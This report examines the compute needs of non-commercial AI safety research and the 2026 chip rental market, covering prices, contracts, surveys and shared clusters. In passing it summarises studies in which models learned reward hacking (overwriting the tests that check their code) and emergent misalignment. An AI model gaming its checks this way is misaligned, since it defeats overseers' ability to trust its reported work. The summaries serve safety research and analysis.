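# Access to compute for non-commercial AI safety research, and what market allocation does to it

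## What do AI safety researchers need computing power for?

AI safety research studies how AI systems come to behave in ways their makers did not intend, and how to detect and prevent such behavior. Much of this research is experimental. Researchers train a model to misbehave and then try to undo the damage, or examine the numbers inside a model while it composes an answer. These experiments require compute, the processing power to train, adapt, run or examine AI models. Universities, non-profits and public institutes need the same chips that companies buy to build and sell AI products, so they are in a market where the biggest customers expect to earn their money back. How much this limits their research depends on how much compute it uses, which ranges from none to around 20,000 hours of chip time for a single training run.

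### Chips, and how people count them

An AI chip does simple arithmetic, mostly multiplication and addition, on many numbers at once. This suits language models, which are long lists of numbers (called parameters, or weights) that must be worked through to produce each fragment of text. *What you need to know about AI chips*, an overview by the research institute Epoch AI, lists Nvidia's GPUs, Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium series among the leading kinds. Chips are usually compared with Nvidia's H100, which came out in 2022 at about $34,000 each. The safety studies below used between one and a few hundred chips, while a frontier project needs tens or hundreds of thousands. Several of the studies used the H200, which is essentially an H100 with more memory, according to IFP, a Washington think tank.

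People rent chips, and grant-makers award them, by the GPU-hour, which is one chip for one hour, whether or not it does useful work. The number of operations a chip performs in that hour depends on the chip and the software. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) measured an average of 558 trillion operations per second on each of their H100s, 56% of Nvidia's stated peak. That comes to about 2 × 10¹⁸ operations per GPU-hour.

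Because chips differ so much in processing power, analysts measure large, mixed stocks of them in H100-equivalents, the number of H100s that would have the same total power. Epoch AI's *AI chips* page puts shipments of Google's TPUs by the manufacturer Broadcom in the third quarter of 2026 at roughly 800,000 chips, or 2 million H100-equivalents. The world's cumulative stock had already passed 15 million H100-equivalents when Epoch published *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*, and the capacity that chipmakers add each quarter has been doubling about every nine months.

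### Training, fine-tuning, running and looking inside

Running a finished model is called inference. The model takes in and produces text as tokens, fragments about the size of a short word, and each token requires roughly two operations per parameter. Training requires more operations per token because the computer also has to work backwards through the model to calculate how to adjust each parameter. The standard estimate for a training run is C = 6PD, where C is the number of operations, P the number of parameters and D the number of tokens in the training text.

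O'Brien and colleagues trained models with 6.86 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens each. Training took 8.32 operations per parameter per token, rather than the 6 in the standard estimate, mostly because they saved memory by computing some intermediate results twice. Each model therefore needed 3.14 × 10²² operations, which took 15,632 GPU-hours, or about five days on 128 H100s.

Fine-tuning means continuing to train a finished model on a small amount of new text, often a few thousand examples. The arithmetic is the same, but D is much smaller. *In-Training Defenses against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (2025) estimates that a hundred fine-tuning runs of a 7-billion-parameter model, with 6,000 examples each, take about 80 hours on one A100, the generation before the H100, or less than an hour per run. The same estimate puts fine-tuning at nine times the compute of running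 the model over the same text, partly because of the backward step and partly because the chip works less efficiently.

Inspecting a model's internal states (the intermediate numbers it computes on the way to an answer) often takes little more arithmetic than running the model. But the researcher needs the weights, loaded on a machine they control with enough memory to hold them. A model with 70 billion parameters in the common two-byte format takes up 140 gigabytes, while an H100 GPU has 80 gigabytes of memory.

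### Who does this work outside companies

Non-commercial safety research comes from universities, non-profits, public institutes and independent researchers, who publish their results rather than sell them. These groups often work together. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard et al., 2026) has authors from Geodesic Research, a small research group; the universities of Cambridge and Oxford; and the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body; as well as an independent researcher. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), an American non-profit, has run a cluster of 256 A100 GPUs for non-commercial safety researchers, whose users have included professors at Berkeley, Stanford and ETH Zurich. CAIS says many researchers outside industry cannot pursue advanced safety work because large models are so expensive to run.

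AI companies also have safety teams, which use largely the same methods. Some outside researchers work with company staff, for example through a fellowship run by Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. The most relevant difference is that company teams can also experiment on models and training systems that nobody outside the company has.

### From an argument on paper to a fleet of agents

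Some safety research consists of reasoning that needs no more computing power than a laptop provides. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), for example, argues that handing AI systems the job of making their successors safe could go wrong even if the systems are not sabotaging anything. Much of the research, it argues, consists of fuzzy tasks whose results people cannot easily check, so the output could look convincing and still contain errors that neither humans nor machines catch.

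Testing a model through an API costs a little more. An API lets outsiders send queries to a model that runs and stays on its developer's chips, and researchers pay by the amount of text instead of by the GPU-hour. In *Steering RL Training* (2025), Aria Wong, who was about to join the MATS training programme for safety researchers, had Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 grade a smaller model's answers. The project's page on the crowdfunding site Manifund, *Mitigating reward hacking through RL training interventions*, puts the cost of those API calls at $884. Wong was using Haiku as a grader, not testing it, but API calls are paid for in the same way in both cases. A single bill is weak evidence of what API tests cost in general, though, and a test in which a model works on a task for hours uses far more text than a multiple-choice question.

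Interpretability researchers try to work out what goes on inside a model. They usually rely on open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. One subject they study is emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning a model on bad examples from one narrow field makes it behave badly in others. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) compares three fine-tuned models, one each for medicine, finance and sport, which gave misaligned answers to between 27% and 35% of prompts from outside their own field. If all three share the same internal mechanism, one remedy might work for all of them.

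Such studies are cheap by the standards of the field. *Hidden-State Privacy Has an Empty Middle* (2026), which examines what information hidden states reveal, took about 112 productive hours on H100s and some 120 hours on a smaller chip, and cost roughly $1,220 in total. Studying very large open models costs more. NSF's *NAIRR at 2 years* describes the National Deep Inference Fabric at Northeastern University, which is meant to let American researchers explore the internal computations of large models on shared public machines. NAIRR is the US government's programme for giving researchers AI computing resources.

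Each fine-tuning run is small, but a study can need many of them. *In-Training Defenses against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* tests ways of preventing emergent misalignment during fine-tuning, and used about 1,000 GPU-hours on single A100s and the smaller A40s. That is over a thousand times the GPU time in the paper's example estimate for one run. The total is high because the study compares several defences on several datasets and repeats each combination to check that the result was not luck.

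Reinforcement learning also increases the compute each run needs. A model attempts tasks and a scoring program rewards the attempts that succeed, so the model has to write many answers before it can learn from them. In *Steering RL Training*, a model of 4 billion parameters practised coding problems with a deliberate loophole that let it overwrite the tests that checked its work. Training ran for 200 steps, with 16 attempts at each problem, and took about three hours on four H200s, or about 12 GPU-hours. By the end, the model exploited the loophole on about 79% of the evaluation problems, having almost never done so before. Safety researchers call this reward hacking, and the project compared several ways to prevent it, each with three training runs.

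Runs that needed five GPUs took about three and a half hours and cost about $60, which implies a price of about $3.40 per GPU-hour. Wong spent $7,025 on GPU rental for the whole comparison, which would have bought about 2,000 GPU-hours at that price.

All of these figures are best read as minimums. The 1,000 hours for *In-Training Defenses* exclude preliminary experiments that the paper does not report. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (2026), another reinforcement learning study, ran on two or three H100s at a time and, according to its appendix, had failed jobs, relaunches and extra runs beyond those in its tables. For *Hidden-State Privacy Has an Empty Middle*, the researchers paid for about 190 hours of idle machines, restarts and failed launches on top of the 112 productive hours.

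Compute needs rise sharply for research that involves pre-training, the first and longest stage of building a model. A safety researcher might repeat this stage to find out what a model is like if it has never read certain things, or has read more of others. O'Brien and colleagues, most of them at UK AISI and the non-profit EleutherAI, removed text on dangerous biology from the training data. The resulting models resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning designed to restore the knowledge. Tice and colleagues added text instead. They found that when invented documents about AIs behaving well made up about 1% of the training data, the model chose the misaligned option on 9% of test questions, down from 45%. Each of their runs took about 20,000 H100-hours, and they avoided most of one run by starting their baseline from a model that O'Brien and colleagues had already trained and released.

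Training compute depends mainly on the size of the model and its dataset. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) reports 790 GPU-hours for a model with 1.7 billion parameters trained on 100 billion tokens, and 6,300 for one with 3 billion parameters trained on 500 billion tokens. Both used GH200 chips, which combine an H100-class GPU with a CPU. The 6PD formula, which multiplies parameters by tokens, predicts that the larger run would need about nine times as much compute, and it used eight times as many GPU-hours. All of these models are small next to commercial ones, and O'Brien and colleagues did not try to match the best models of the same size.

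The newest use of compute is running groups of AI agents that propose experiments, write and run the code, and interpret the results. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues had nine Claude agents work on how to train a strong model using only a weaker model's judgments. After 800 agent-hours, the agents had recovered 97% of the performance lost by relying on the weak model, compared with 23% for two of the human researchers, who spent a week tuning older methods. The agents' work cost about $18,000 in compute and API calls, or $22 per agent-hour.

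In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) gave five agents up to 48 hours on each of ten known faults, such as deception and sycophancy. Each method the agents tried took about half an hour of training on one H200. With roughly 150 scored methods per fault, that adds up to about 75 GPU-hours of training, far less than a pre-training run. The agents cost about $4 an hour in API calls, not counting the chips for the experiments. Fleets of agents still belong at the compute-heavy end of safety research, because the method has no natural stopping point. A human researcher can keep only so many experiments going, but Wen and colleagues already write of thousands of agents working in parallel.

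### Chips are one thing, access to models another

Even a researcher with enough money cannot study everything, because the most capable models are not for sale in the form that much research requires. A customer can buy answers from Claude, but not its weights or Anthropic's training system. Bucknall and Trager (2023) interviewed researchers for *Structured access for third-party research on frontier AI models* and found that lack of access to relevant models frequently limited their work, although what they needed varied a great deal from one area to another.

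Some safety research needs access to a company's models and training details as well as computing power. The clearest recent example comes from UK AISI, a government institute with plenty of hardware by academic standards. Anthropic had reported that models which learned to cheat on coding tasks in its own training environments went on to misbehave in unrelated ways. Golechha, Black and Bloom wanted to build on this finding. They had the chips to train open models of up to 120 billion parameters, but they did not have Claude's weights or the details of Anthropic's training. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* describes the resulting uncertainty about whether the finding holds elsewhere as a blocker for their follow-up work, so they rebuilt the experiment with open models and tools. Most of their models learned to cheat, but the wider misbehaviour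 was inconsistent, and in two models it increased before any reinforcement learning had taken place, which Anthropic had not seen. More GPU-hours on open models can help narrow down whether the model or the training explains the difference, but they cannot settle the question for Claude.

Researchers inside Anthropic can answer the same kind of question by asking colleagues. Wen and colleagues tried one of their agents' best ideas on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system, and found an improvement too small to distinguish from noise, a useful negative result that no outsider could have obtained at any price. Chen and colleagues had an agent work on an early, unreleased version of Claude Opus 4.8. According to Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures*, the agent closed 65% of that version's safety gap within 60 hours, compared with 72% for the released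 model. The test covered only the ten faults in the study, so it doesn't show that the agent could replace the rest of the company's safety training.

The weights of open models are free to download, but researchers still run out of chips to use them on. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) trained each of its smaller misbehaving models, of 7 to 20 billion parameters, five times with different random seeds, but trained each of its 70-billion-parameter models only once, "due to compute constraints". With one run, researchers can't tell a real effect from one caused by the choice of seed. Some questions may also need models larger than 70 billion parameters. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) found consistent emergent misalignment in only 2 of 12 open models, concentrated above 200 billion parameters. At two bytes per parameter, the weights alone of a model that size fill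 the memory of five H100s.

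## How does the market divide scarce compute?

A research group that needs five H100s and does not own them has to rent them, and in 2026 the rental market was crowded. The market allocates compute to whoever can and will pay its price. Besides an hourly price, a rental contract has a length, a start date and a payment schedule, and any of these can shut out a group that could have afforded the hours it needed.

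### How chips reach the people who rent them

Most researchers deal with a cloud company rather than a chipmaker. The largest clouds are the hyperscalers, such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google, which rent out computing of every kind and use a lot of it themselves. Neoclouds, such as CoreWeave, Nebius and Lambda, are younger, smaller companies that specialise in renting out AI chips.

Big buyers have an advantage before any rental begins. The New Indian Express reports that large technology companies secure their supply through long-term agreements, while smaller clouds and start-ups have less bargaining power and may pay more. AI chips also need memory chips, which the research firm TrendForce expects to remain scarce through 2027. Laboratories that prefer to own their hardware face the same shortage. Nvidia's RTX PRO 6000, a workstation card, cost about $8,565 at its launch in March 2025,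 and Nvidia's American online shop now lists it at $16,000.

Neoclouds have to build and equip a data centre long before it earns anything, mostly with borrowed money. IT-Online's *Despite record AI growth, neoclouds’ finances are under pressure* (2026), drawing on analysis by GlobalData, reports that they need tens of billions of dollars to deliver what they have already sold, and may fail to deliver it if lenders pull back. They therefore have a strong reason to prefer customers who commit to large, long-term contracts. Anthropic committed about $45 billion to the neocloud Nscale and $35 billion to Lambda in 2026. Some clouds also need Nvidia's financial backing to buy its equipment (Observer, *Even Nvidia’s Rivals Are Buying Jensen Huang’s Rubin Chips*, 2026).

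SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* found that buyers across the market had already booked all the new capacity due to come online until August or September 2026. A research group whose grant arrived in spring 2026 would have had to look for whatever capacity was left.

### What a renter can sign

The simplest arrangement is on-demand rental, in which the customer starts a machine, pays by the hour and stops when the work is done. This suits a small group because it requires no commitment, but the group bears any price rise between writing its grant application and running its experiment, and there may be no machine free on the day. Clouds also sell interruptible capacity, often called spot, at a lower price, but can take the machine back. Interruptible machines work for a fine-tuning run of under an hour but are much more awkward for a pre-training run on 128 chips, since losing one machine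 usually means restarting all of them from the last saved copy.

Customers who know when they will need chips can reserve them for a fixed period. Amazon sells such reservations as Capacity Blocks, and raised the price from $5.19 to $5.97 per H100-hour between August and October, according to Westenberg's *Is Compute the New Oil?*. Most neoclouds charge much less for the same chip, though Lambda, Nebius and Runpod have also raised their list prices.

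The biggest customers sign multi-year contracts for compute. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) cites reports that OpenAI rents mostly on long-term contracts. It also assumes that Anthropic paid about $1.95 per H100-equivalent hour in 2024. That is probably less than the going rate for a one-year rental, partly because of multi-year discounts and partly because Anthropic uses cheaper chips from Amazon and Google.

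Customers who cannot commit to a long contract should expect to pay considerably more for compute. Benzinga's *IREN Q1 2027 Earnings Call Transcript* describes two contracts signed in 2026 by IREN, a cloud company that owns its data centres and secures its own power. A five-year contract brings in $22 million a year per megawatt of computing equipment, and a shorter one brings in more than $40 million. The contracts may cover different chips, so the difference in length may not explain the whole gap in price.

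The five-year customer is also paying about 90% of the cost of the chips in advance. IREN has been borrowing for chips at between 6% and 9.5%, so the prepayment saves it a lot of interest and reduces what it would lose if the customer disappeared. Few research groups could pay that much upfront. *Deep Ignorance* used 128 chips for its experiments. At the H100's launch price of about $34,000 each, prepaying 90% of their cost would take $3.9 million before the first experiment.

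Even customers who can pay for a year of compute may not be able to buy it. In April, Tunguz (2026), a venture capitalist who writes about the chip market, reported that CoreWeave had raised its prices by 20% and its minimum contract from one year to three. A group on a one-year grant cannot promise to pay for the second and third years.

Chinese contracts have similar terms. In October, Shanghai Metals Market's *A100 monthly rental prices catch up* described an offer of 64 H200 machines for five years, with two months' rent as a deposit and another two months' paid in advance. Customers used to sign such contracts to protect themselves against price changes, but now they sign them mainly to secure the chips.

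Small customers sometimes get a bargain. Shanghai Metals Market's *H20 Beijing-Tianjin-Hebei Lower Bound Loosens* reports that the owner of three spare machines with H20s, a weaker Nvidia chip, was asking 38,000 yuan a month for each, against a regional average of 42,500. The owner had little bargaining power because three machines are little use to a big company. The customer would have to pay three months' rent plus a deposit of one month's rent, rent for at least a quarter, and check the machines and the penalty clauses carefully.

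Long contracts can also leave customers overpaying. Latent Space's *$2 H100s* recounts that rents in the first H100 shortage started at about $4.70 an hour and rose above $8 before the market collapsed. In a sponsored article in The Information, Roman Chernin of Nebius recalled start-ups signing "crazy three- and four-year deals" without knowing whether they would still exist at the end. Customers who had locked in those rates were soon paying far more than new ones. A research group renting by the hour would have done better in 2024, and again in early 2026, when prices briefly fell.

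Large customers don't always pay less. IREN says a leading AI developer took more H100s at double the original price, and Colette Kress, Nvidia's finance chief, told investors that customers renewing multi-year rentals of Hopper chips (the H100 and H200) had agreed to pay up to twice their old rate. Nvidia has an interest in showing its chips hold their value, but the two statements agree. The large customers accepted these prices to be certain of having chips at all.

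### Rental prices in 2026

Much of the public price data comes from two young companies. Ornn publishes an index and also brokers short-term capacity for start-ups. According to Newcomer's *Compute Crunch?*, Silicon Data collects prices from around 100 sources and does no brokering.

The H100 and the newer B200 both dropped to about 23% below their January prices during the first quarter of the year, according to a Russian article on Ornn's data, *ИИ возвращает в строй старые видеокарты Nvidia* (2026). Demand then returned. Tunguz reported that the B200 rose from $2.31 an hour in early March to $4.95 in late April on Ornn's index, and that jumps in its price tended to come around the release of major AI models. That may be a real effect, but developers release models so often that many jumps would fall near a release by chance.

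The H100's rental price rose later. It stayed fairly steady until early May, then climbed to a record $2.94 on 25 May, according to LeoDex's *H100 GPU rental rates retreat after May spike, Bloomberg Terminal index shows* (2026). It was down to $2.69 in early August and up to $3.28 on 7 September. That day, Ornn put the H200 at $4.56 and the B200 at $6.75, nearly three times the B200's March price. The Korean report *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑* (정, 2026) gives the August and September figures and links the H100's rise to companies that turned to it because they could not get enough newer chips.

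Even the six-year-old A100 costs more to rent than it did in January. In October it averaged 6.77 yuan (roughly one US dollar) an hour in China's Yangtze River Delta, where the lowest price on offer had just risen 8.6% in a day.

By late November the most expensive chips were getting cheaper. The B300, a more powerful relative of the B200, fell from $7.72 an hour at the end of October to $7.19 about four weeks later, compared with $4.55 a year before, according to figures from the start-up Liquid Compute in The Business Times' *Asia data centres sound out US clients to replace China demand*. Asian data centres had lost their Chinese customers because of new American export rules and were offering the spare capacity to American customers.

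Other chips rose in price instead. On a different index, the B200 rose 4.7% in the week to 28 November, and the H100 and H200 also rose, according to a summary on the page of EconoTimes' *Nvidia’s B200 Rental Data Covers Spot and Fixed-Term Contracts* (2026). The B300 was then about 14% more expensive than the B200. If the two indices agree on the B300's price, the B200 cost around $6.30.

Token prices, by contrast, have fallen. Kress said they had dropped by nearly 60% since May. A researcher who only sends queries to a model may therefore be paying less than in the spring, while one who needs a machine to train or inspect a model is paying more. Ornn's *The Economics of Open-Weight Inference* estimates that the cheapest suitable open-weight model completes a task for about a fifth of what a comparable closed model costs.

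### Two versions of the same price rise

In late October, two news reports gave different figures for how much rents had risen since January, though both used the same Ornn data via the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z).

| Chip | Asianet Newsable | *ИИ возвращает в строй старые видеокарты Nvidia* |
|---|---|---|
| H200 | 160% | 143% |
| B200 | 120% | 111% |
| RTX PRO 6000 | about 65% | 73% |
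| H100 | 35% | 54% |
| A100 | a rise, with no figure | 9% |

The original, by Sternstein (2026) in a16z's newsletter *Charts of the Week*, compares rental prices with those at the start of the year and, separately, with what each chip would cost if its rent had fallen in a straight line over a six-year life. Sternstein gives a range of 9% to 143% for the second comparison. The lowest and highest figures in the Russian article are the same, so it seems to have mistaken the gap from the straight line for the rise since January.

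Asianet Newsable's figures, a 35% rise for the H100 and 160% for the H200, are the ones to use because it keeps the two comparisons separate. Sternstein's text does not state the rise for each chip, so the exact numbers depend on Asianet Newsable having read the charts correctly. Some caution is also needed because a16z has invested in Ornn (a16z crypto, *Investing in Ornn*), which benefits from public interest in compute prices.

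### Why the indices disagree

In the same week in mid-October, the H100 averaged $2.74 an hour in an index of completed neocloud rentals, while the median advertised rate was $3.53 (EconoTimes, *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour*, 2026). For a training run that uses 20,000 GPU-hours, the difference is nearly $16,000.

The lower figure comes from what customers paid, and gives more weight to large rentals. The higher one comes from 36 listed on-demand rates at 34 providers. Anyone with a credit card can get a listed rate, but customers renting many chips can negotiate. The listed rate is therefore probably the better guide for a small group, although the transaction price better reflects the market as a whole.

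Indices also differ in which sellers they cover. Silicon Data's *LLM Token Expenditure Index (SDLLMTK)* page lists separate neocloud and hyperscaler versions of its H100 and A100 indices. The separation is useful because Amazon's reserved H100s cost more than twice the neocloud transaction price. SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* describes an index that combines cloud and marketplace prices with surveys of what customers pay under contract.

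The date of a price also matters. The transaction index stood at about $2.62 in mid-September, about nine days after Ornn's figure of $3.28. The two may measure different things, or the price may have fallen by a fifth. A fall that large is plausible because Ornn's own figure had moved between the mid-$2 range and more than $3 within a month.

None of these indices covers much of what the largest customers pay. The great majority of compute deals are private, according to Interfax's *Platts начнет публиковать индикаторы стоимости вычислительных мощностей для ИИ*. Platts, part of S&P Global Energy, is a price-reporting agency best known for oil and gas. In December it began publishing daily on-demand and interruptible prices for four Nvidia chips, using data from neoclouds. It plans to add prices for future delivery.

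Futures contracts would let a customer fix next year's price without signing a long rental. The exchange operator CME plans to offer them based on Silicon Data's indices, and its rival ICE plans to use Ornn's, but as of November regulators had approved neither.

### When sellers ration

When sellers have too many customers, they can raise the price, but they can also ration compute by some other rule, as they did in 2026. CoreWeave's three-year minimum, for example, turns away customers who would pay the going rate for a single year.

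AI developers are short of chips too, and must divide what they have between products, customers and research. Tunguz quotes Sarah Friar, OpenAI's finance chief, as saying the company was making "very tough trades" and not pursuing some projects because it lacked compute. In his summary of the same post, he adds that the shortage had forced OpenAI to cancel products and caused outages at Anthropic.

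Most subscribers are more likely to notice a usage limit. Companies sell access to closed models through subscriptions with a usage allowance, and Ornn points out that the provider can reset it. A customer who runs out can pay the listed price per token for more. For a researcher running agents around the clock, a smaller allowance has the same effect as a price rise, even if the subscription fee doesn't change.

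Some models are not on general sale. In April, Anthropic was limiting its newest one to roughly forty organisations, which the venture capitalist Tunguz attributes to both limited capacity and security concerns. He expects providers to keep their best models for their most profitable or strategic customers. Smaller companies already do something similar. When the video app Higgsfield suddenly became popular, it gave priority to paying users and to regions that brought in more revenue, and offered limited free access elsewhere.

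### Who uses the world's AI compute

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much compute, owned or rented, five leading developers were using at the end of 2025.

| Developer | Median estimate (H100-equivalents) | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 |
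| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 |

At full power, OpenAI's chips could finish a 20,000-hour safety training run in about 40 seconds. But in 2025 OpenAI used roughly half of its compute to serve customers rather than for research.

The OpenAI estimate is among the better founded, because the company has disclosed that its data centres had 1.9 gigawatts of electrical power at the end of 2025. Epoch calculates how many chips that would run, assuming that OpenAI's mix of chips resembles what Nvidia was selling at the time. The main doubts are whether the 1.9 gigawatts includes cooling and other overheads, and how long new chips take to go into service. As a check, Epoch also calculated a figure from OpenAI's reported spending of $16.3 billion on cloud compute in 2025, and got 1.64 million H100-equivalents. It is also unclear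 whether to count the chips on which Microsoft runs OpenAI's models for its own customers, which could add up to about 25%.

The other estimates need more guesswork. The one for Anthropic rests mainly on a memo that OpenAI wrote for its investors, which is not an ideal source because OpenAI is a competitor. For Google and Meta, Epoch has a reasonable idea of how many chips the parent company owns but not of how many its AI laboratory gets.

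Epoch AI thinks frontier labs use less than half of the world's AI compute. *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) starts from chip sales of about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. Allowing three months for installation, about 16 million were running. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI (now SpaceXAI) used fewer than 4 million of them. Google and Meta owned about a third of the world's total, but they also need chips to choose advertisements and posts, and Google rents many of its chips to other companies. Epoch roughly guesses that Google's and Meta's AI labs used half of the chips the two companies owned, or about 15% of the world total.

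The conclusion is less certain than the title suggests. Epoch's later median estimates for the five developers total about 6.1 million H100-equivalents, or 38% of 16 million. But if installation takes six months, only about 12 million H100-equivalents were running, and the five developers had about half of them.

Epoch does not break down the rest in detail. Likely users include smaller developers of language models, companies running open-weight models, and people building systems for video, biology or robotics. Non-commercial researchers rent from the same pool as these users, so the compute left over by frontier developers is already in use.

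The frontier developers' share is probably growing too. OpenAI's compute quadrupled in 2025 while the world's tripled, and OpenAI planned to spend about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly three times its 2025 spending. Anthropic agreed to pay up to $15 billion a year for all of xAI's Colossus 1 data centre and part of Colossus 2, possibly at a large premium. Epoch considers these two companies the most likely cause of the tight supply and of the roughly 30% rise in rental prices it had seen by May.

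Epoch imagines that OpenAI and Anthropic together start with 20% of the world's compute and quadruple their compute every year while the world total triples. They would have about 40% after two and a half years and about 80% after five. Even with a smaller share, everyone else would have more than ten times as much compute after the first two and a half years. Epoch doubts that chip production could support such growth for long.

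## How much compute do researchers outside companies have, and what does it buy?

Surveys suggest that an academic working on AI typically has a handful of chips for a few days at a time. That is enough for most fine-tuning and much interpretability work on smaller models. Pre-training studies and work on the largest open models require either a place on a large shared cluster or the money to rent one. The same money rented less compute in late 2026 than it did in January.

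### What researchers report having

*Surveying (Dis)Parities and Concerns of Compute Hungry NLP Research* (Lee, Puerto and colleagues, 2023) provides the oldest figures, from a July 2021 survey of 312 people in natural language processing, the field behind today's language models. About a quarter worked in industry, and most of the rest were students or academics. Of the 229 who estimated how many GPUs they could use, 62% had fewer than eight. Fifteen people had more than 100 each, and together they accounted for 86% of all the GPUs in the survey. About 57% of participants said that a lack of compute had stopped them from running an experiment important to one of their projects in the past year.

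People at large companies reported more GPUs than academics did, but the difference was not statistically significant, and a few people with huge allocations accounted for most of it. People at small companies had few GPUs but the least trouble running their experiments, so the number of GPUs is a poor guide to whether someone has enough. Another older survey, by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, also found that academics and industry researchers used similar amounts of hardware, although the academics spent less on it. The academics were more likely to say their needs were growing faster than their access.

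*$100K or 100 Days* (Khandelwal, Yun et al., 2024) surveyed 50 academics at 35 institutions in April 2024 about the compute they could use for a single project. They could typically use four GPUs for days at a time. Those with more compute could use four for weeks, or 8 to 16 for days. Only 10% had any access to H100s, then the newest generation. Two-thirds rated their access at three out of five or lower, where three meant that they could run many but not all of the experiments they wanted.

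One respondent described queues for compute of two to three days, and another said they grew much longer before conference deadlines. Also, 41% said their institution's cluster could not run one job across several machines, so their experiments had to fit on a single server.

About 85% of the researchers had no budget for cloud computing, which prices at the time help to explain. According to Khandelwal and colleagues, a server with eight A100s cost less than $200,000 to own, while reserving a similar one from Amazon for five years cost about $650,000. Before electricity and staff costs, buying was therefore cheaper for a university that kept its server busy more than about a third of the time.

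The sample is small, and Khandelwal and colleagues recruited it through social media, academic Slack channels and word of mouth. People who feel short of chips may be more likely to answer a survey about chips. Even so, *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (Allen and Taufer, 2026) relied on a 2024 survey with the same two findings, four GPUs and 85% without a cloud budget, when it described the state of academic computing in November 2026. Nobody seems to have published a newer count.

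There also does not seem to be a recent survey of safety researchers in particular. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* states that independent researchers and smaller organisations often lack the computing power, money and infrastructure to study training methods as effectively as company researchers, but this is a general judgement rather than a count. The compute costs reported in published safety papers are the next best evidence, though they are biased because they leave out experiments that nobody could afford to run.

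### Shared machines

Researchers who need more compute than their department has can apply for time on a shared machine. In the United States, the National Science Foundation (NSF) funds ACCESS, a programme that allocates supercomputer time. The NSF also leads the pilot of the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR). ACCESS has served more than 2,000 institutions, and the NAIRR pilot supported about 900 research teams and educators in its first two and a half years.

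Even so, use of the national machines is concentrated at R1 universities, the American category for universities that do the most research. According to Allen and Taufer, these universities had about 71% of the users from 2014 to 2023 and used roughly three-quarters of the computing time. The average R1 user therefore got only about 20% more time than the average user elsewhere, so the concentration comes mostly from R1 universities having more users. Some of this is expected, because they employ a large share of the country's researchers. The data also cover every science that uses supercomputers and stop before the NAIRR pilot began, so they are at best a rough guide to who gets AI chips today.

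Money to rent or buy compute has also become harder to get. In the 2025 financial year, the NSF's total funding held steady, but it made about 20% fewer new grants, and the success rate for proposals fell from 26% to 19%. At those rates, a researcher would have to write a little over five proposals on average to win one grant, up from just under four. Each proposal takes weeks of work, and Allen and Taufer point out that universities with fewer support staff leave more of that work to researchers. Research spending at the best-funded American computing departments rose from $28.5 million to $45.5 million in a year, but barely changed at the poorest.

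A few academic clusters are large. Harvard describes the one at its Kempner Institute as among the largest academic AI clusters in the world. *Kempner Institute announces 2026 Accelerator Awards request for proposals* offers faculty up to 64 GPUs for up to 30 days. That is at most 46,080 GPU-hours, enough for two pre-training runs of the size that Tice, Radmard and colleagues used in *Alignment Pretraining*, if all the chips are H100s. Renting that many H100-hours would cost about $126,000 at the mid-October transaction price of $2.74 per hour. The awards are open only to Harvard faculty, and only for research that fits the mission of the institute, which studies natural and artificial intelligence.

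One respondent to a survey by Khandelwal and colleagues expected a national initiative to provide H100s for all Swiss universities, and the survey team confirmed that the number was 10,000. Another respondent, a professor at an American liberal arts college, had four gaming cards in a desktop computer and no cluster.

The cluster that CAIS has run for outside safety researchers is far smaller than the Swiss one. Its 256 A100s have about the same peak speed as 80 H100s. A single group using the whole cluster for a month could complete just under three pre-training runs of 20,000 H100-hours each, but many groups share it. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI alone had about 170 times as much compute as the Swiss cluster at the end of 2025.

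### What four GPUs can do

Four GPUs running for three days provide 288 GPU-hours, which is more than enough for many safety experiments. One reward-hacking run in *Steering RL Training* took about three hours on four H200s, or about 12 GPU-hours. *In-Training Defenses against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* used about 1,000 GPU-hours in total. That would take ten or eleven days on four GPUs, which is possible for a researcher who can keep them for weeks.

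Four GPUs stop being enough when researchers pre-train models, although the limit is less strict than many academics assume. Khandelwal and colleagues measured how long it would take to reproduce several well-known models on the kind of hardware their respondents had. One was Pythia-1B, an open model with a billion parameters, which its developers had trained on 64 GPUs in three days. Four A100s would need 41 days with ordinary settings, or 18 days with the best settings the researchers could find, and would produce the same model either way.

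Part of the saving came from software that uses each GPU more efficiently without a trade-off. The rest came from methods that save memory, for example by splitting the model's parameters among the GPUs instead of keeping a full copy on each. These methods normally slow training down, but the spare memory lets each GPU process more text at once, which made training faster overall for some models. The best combination is hard to guess, and a typical one was slower than using none of these methods, so the researchers tried every combination. This took a few hours for each model and type of GPU.

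Khandelwal and colleagues extrapolated the 18 days from the time taken by a few training steps on random data. A real run would take longer because of crashes and restarts.

More expensive hardware also shortens training. A desktop with two gaming cards, which cost about $4,000 in 2024, could train Pythia-1B in three and a half months. Four H100s, which cost $130,000, could do it in eight days. A doctoral student might accept the slow option for a single model, but a safety study usually compares several models, and a mistake discovered at the end of the first run would add another three and a half months.

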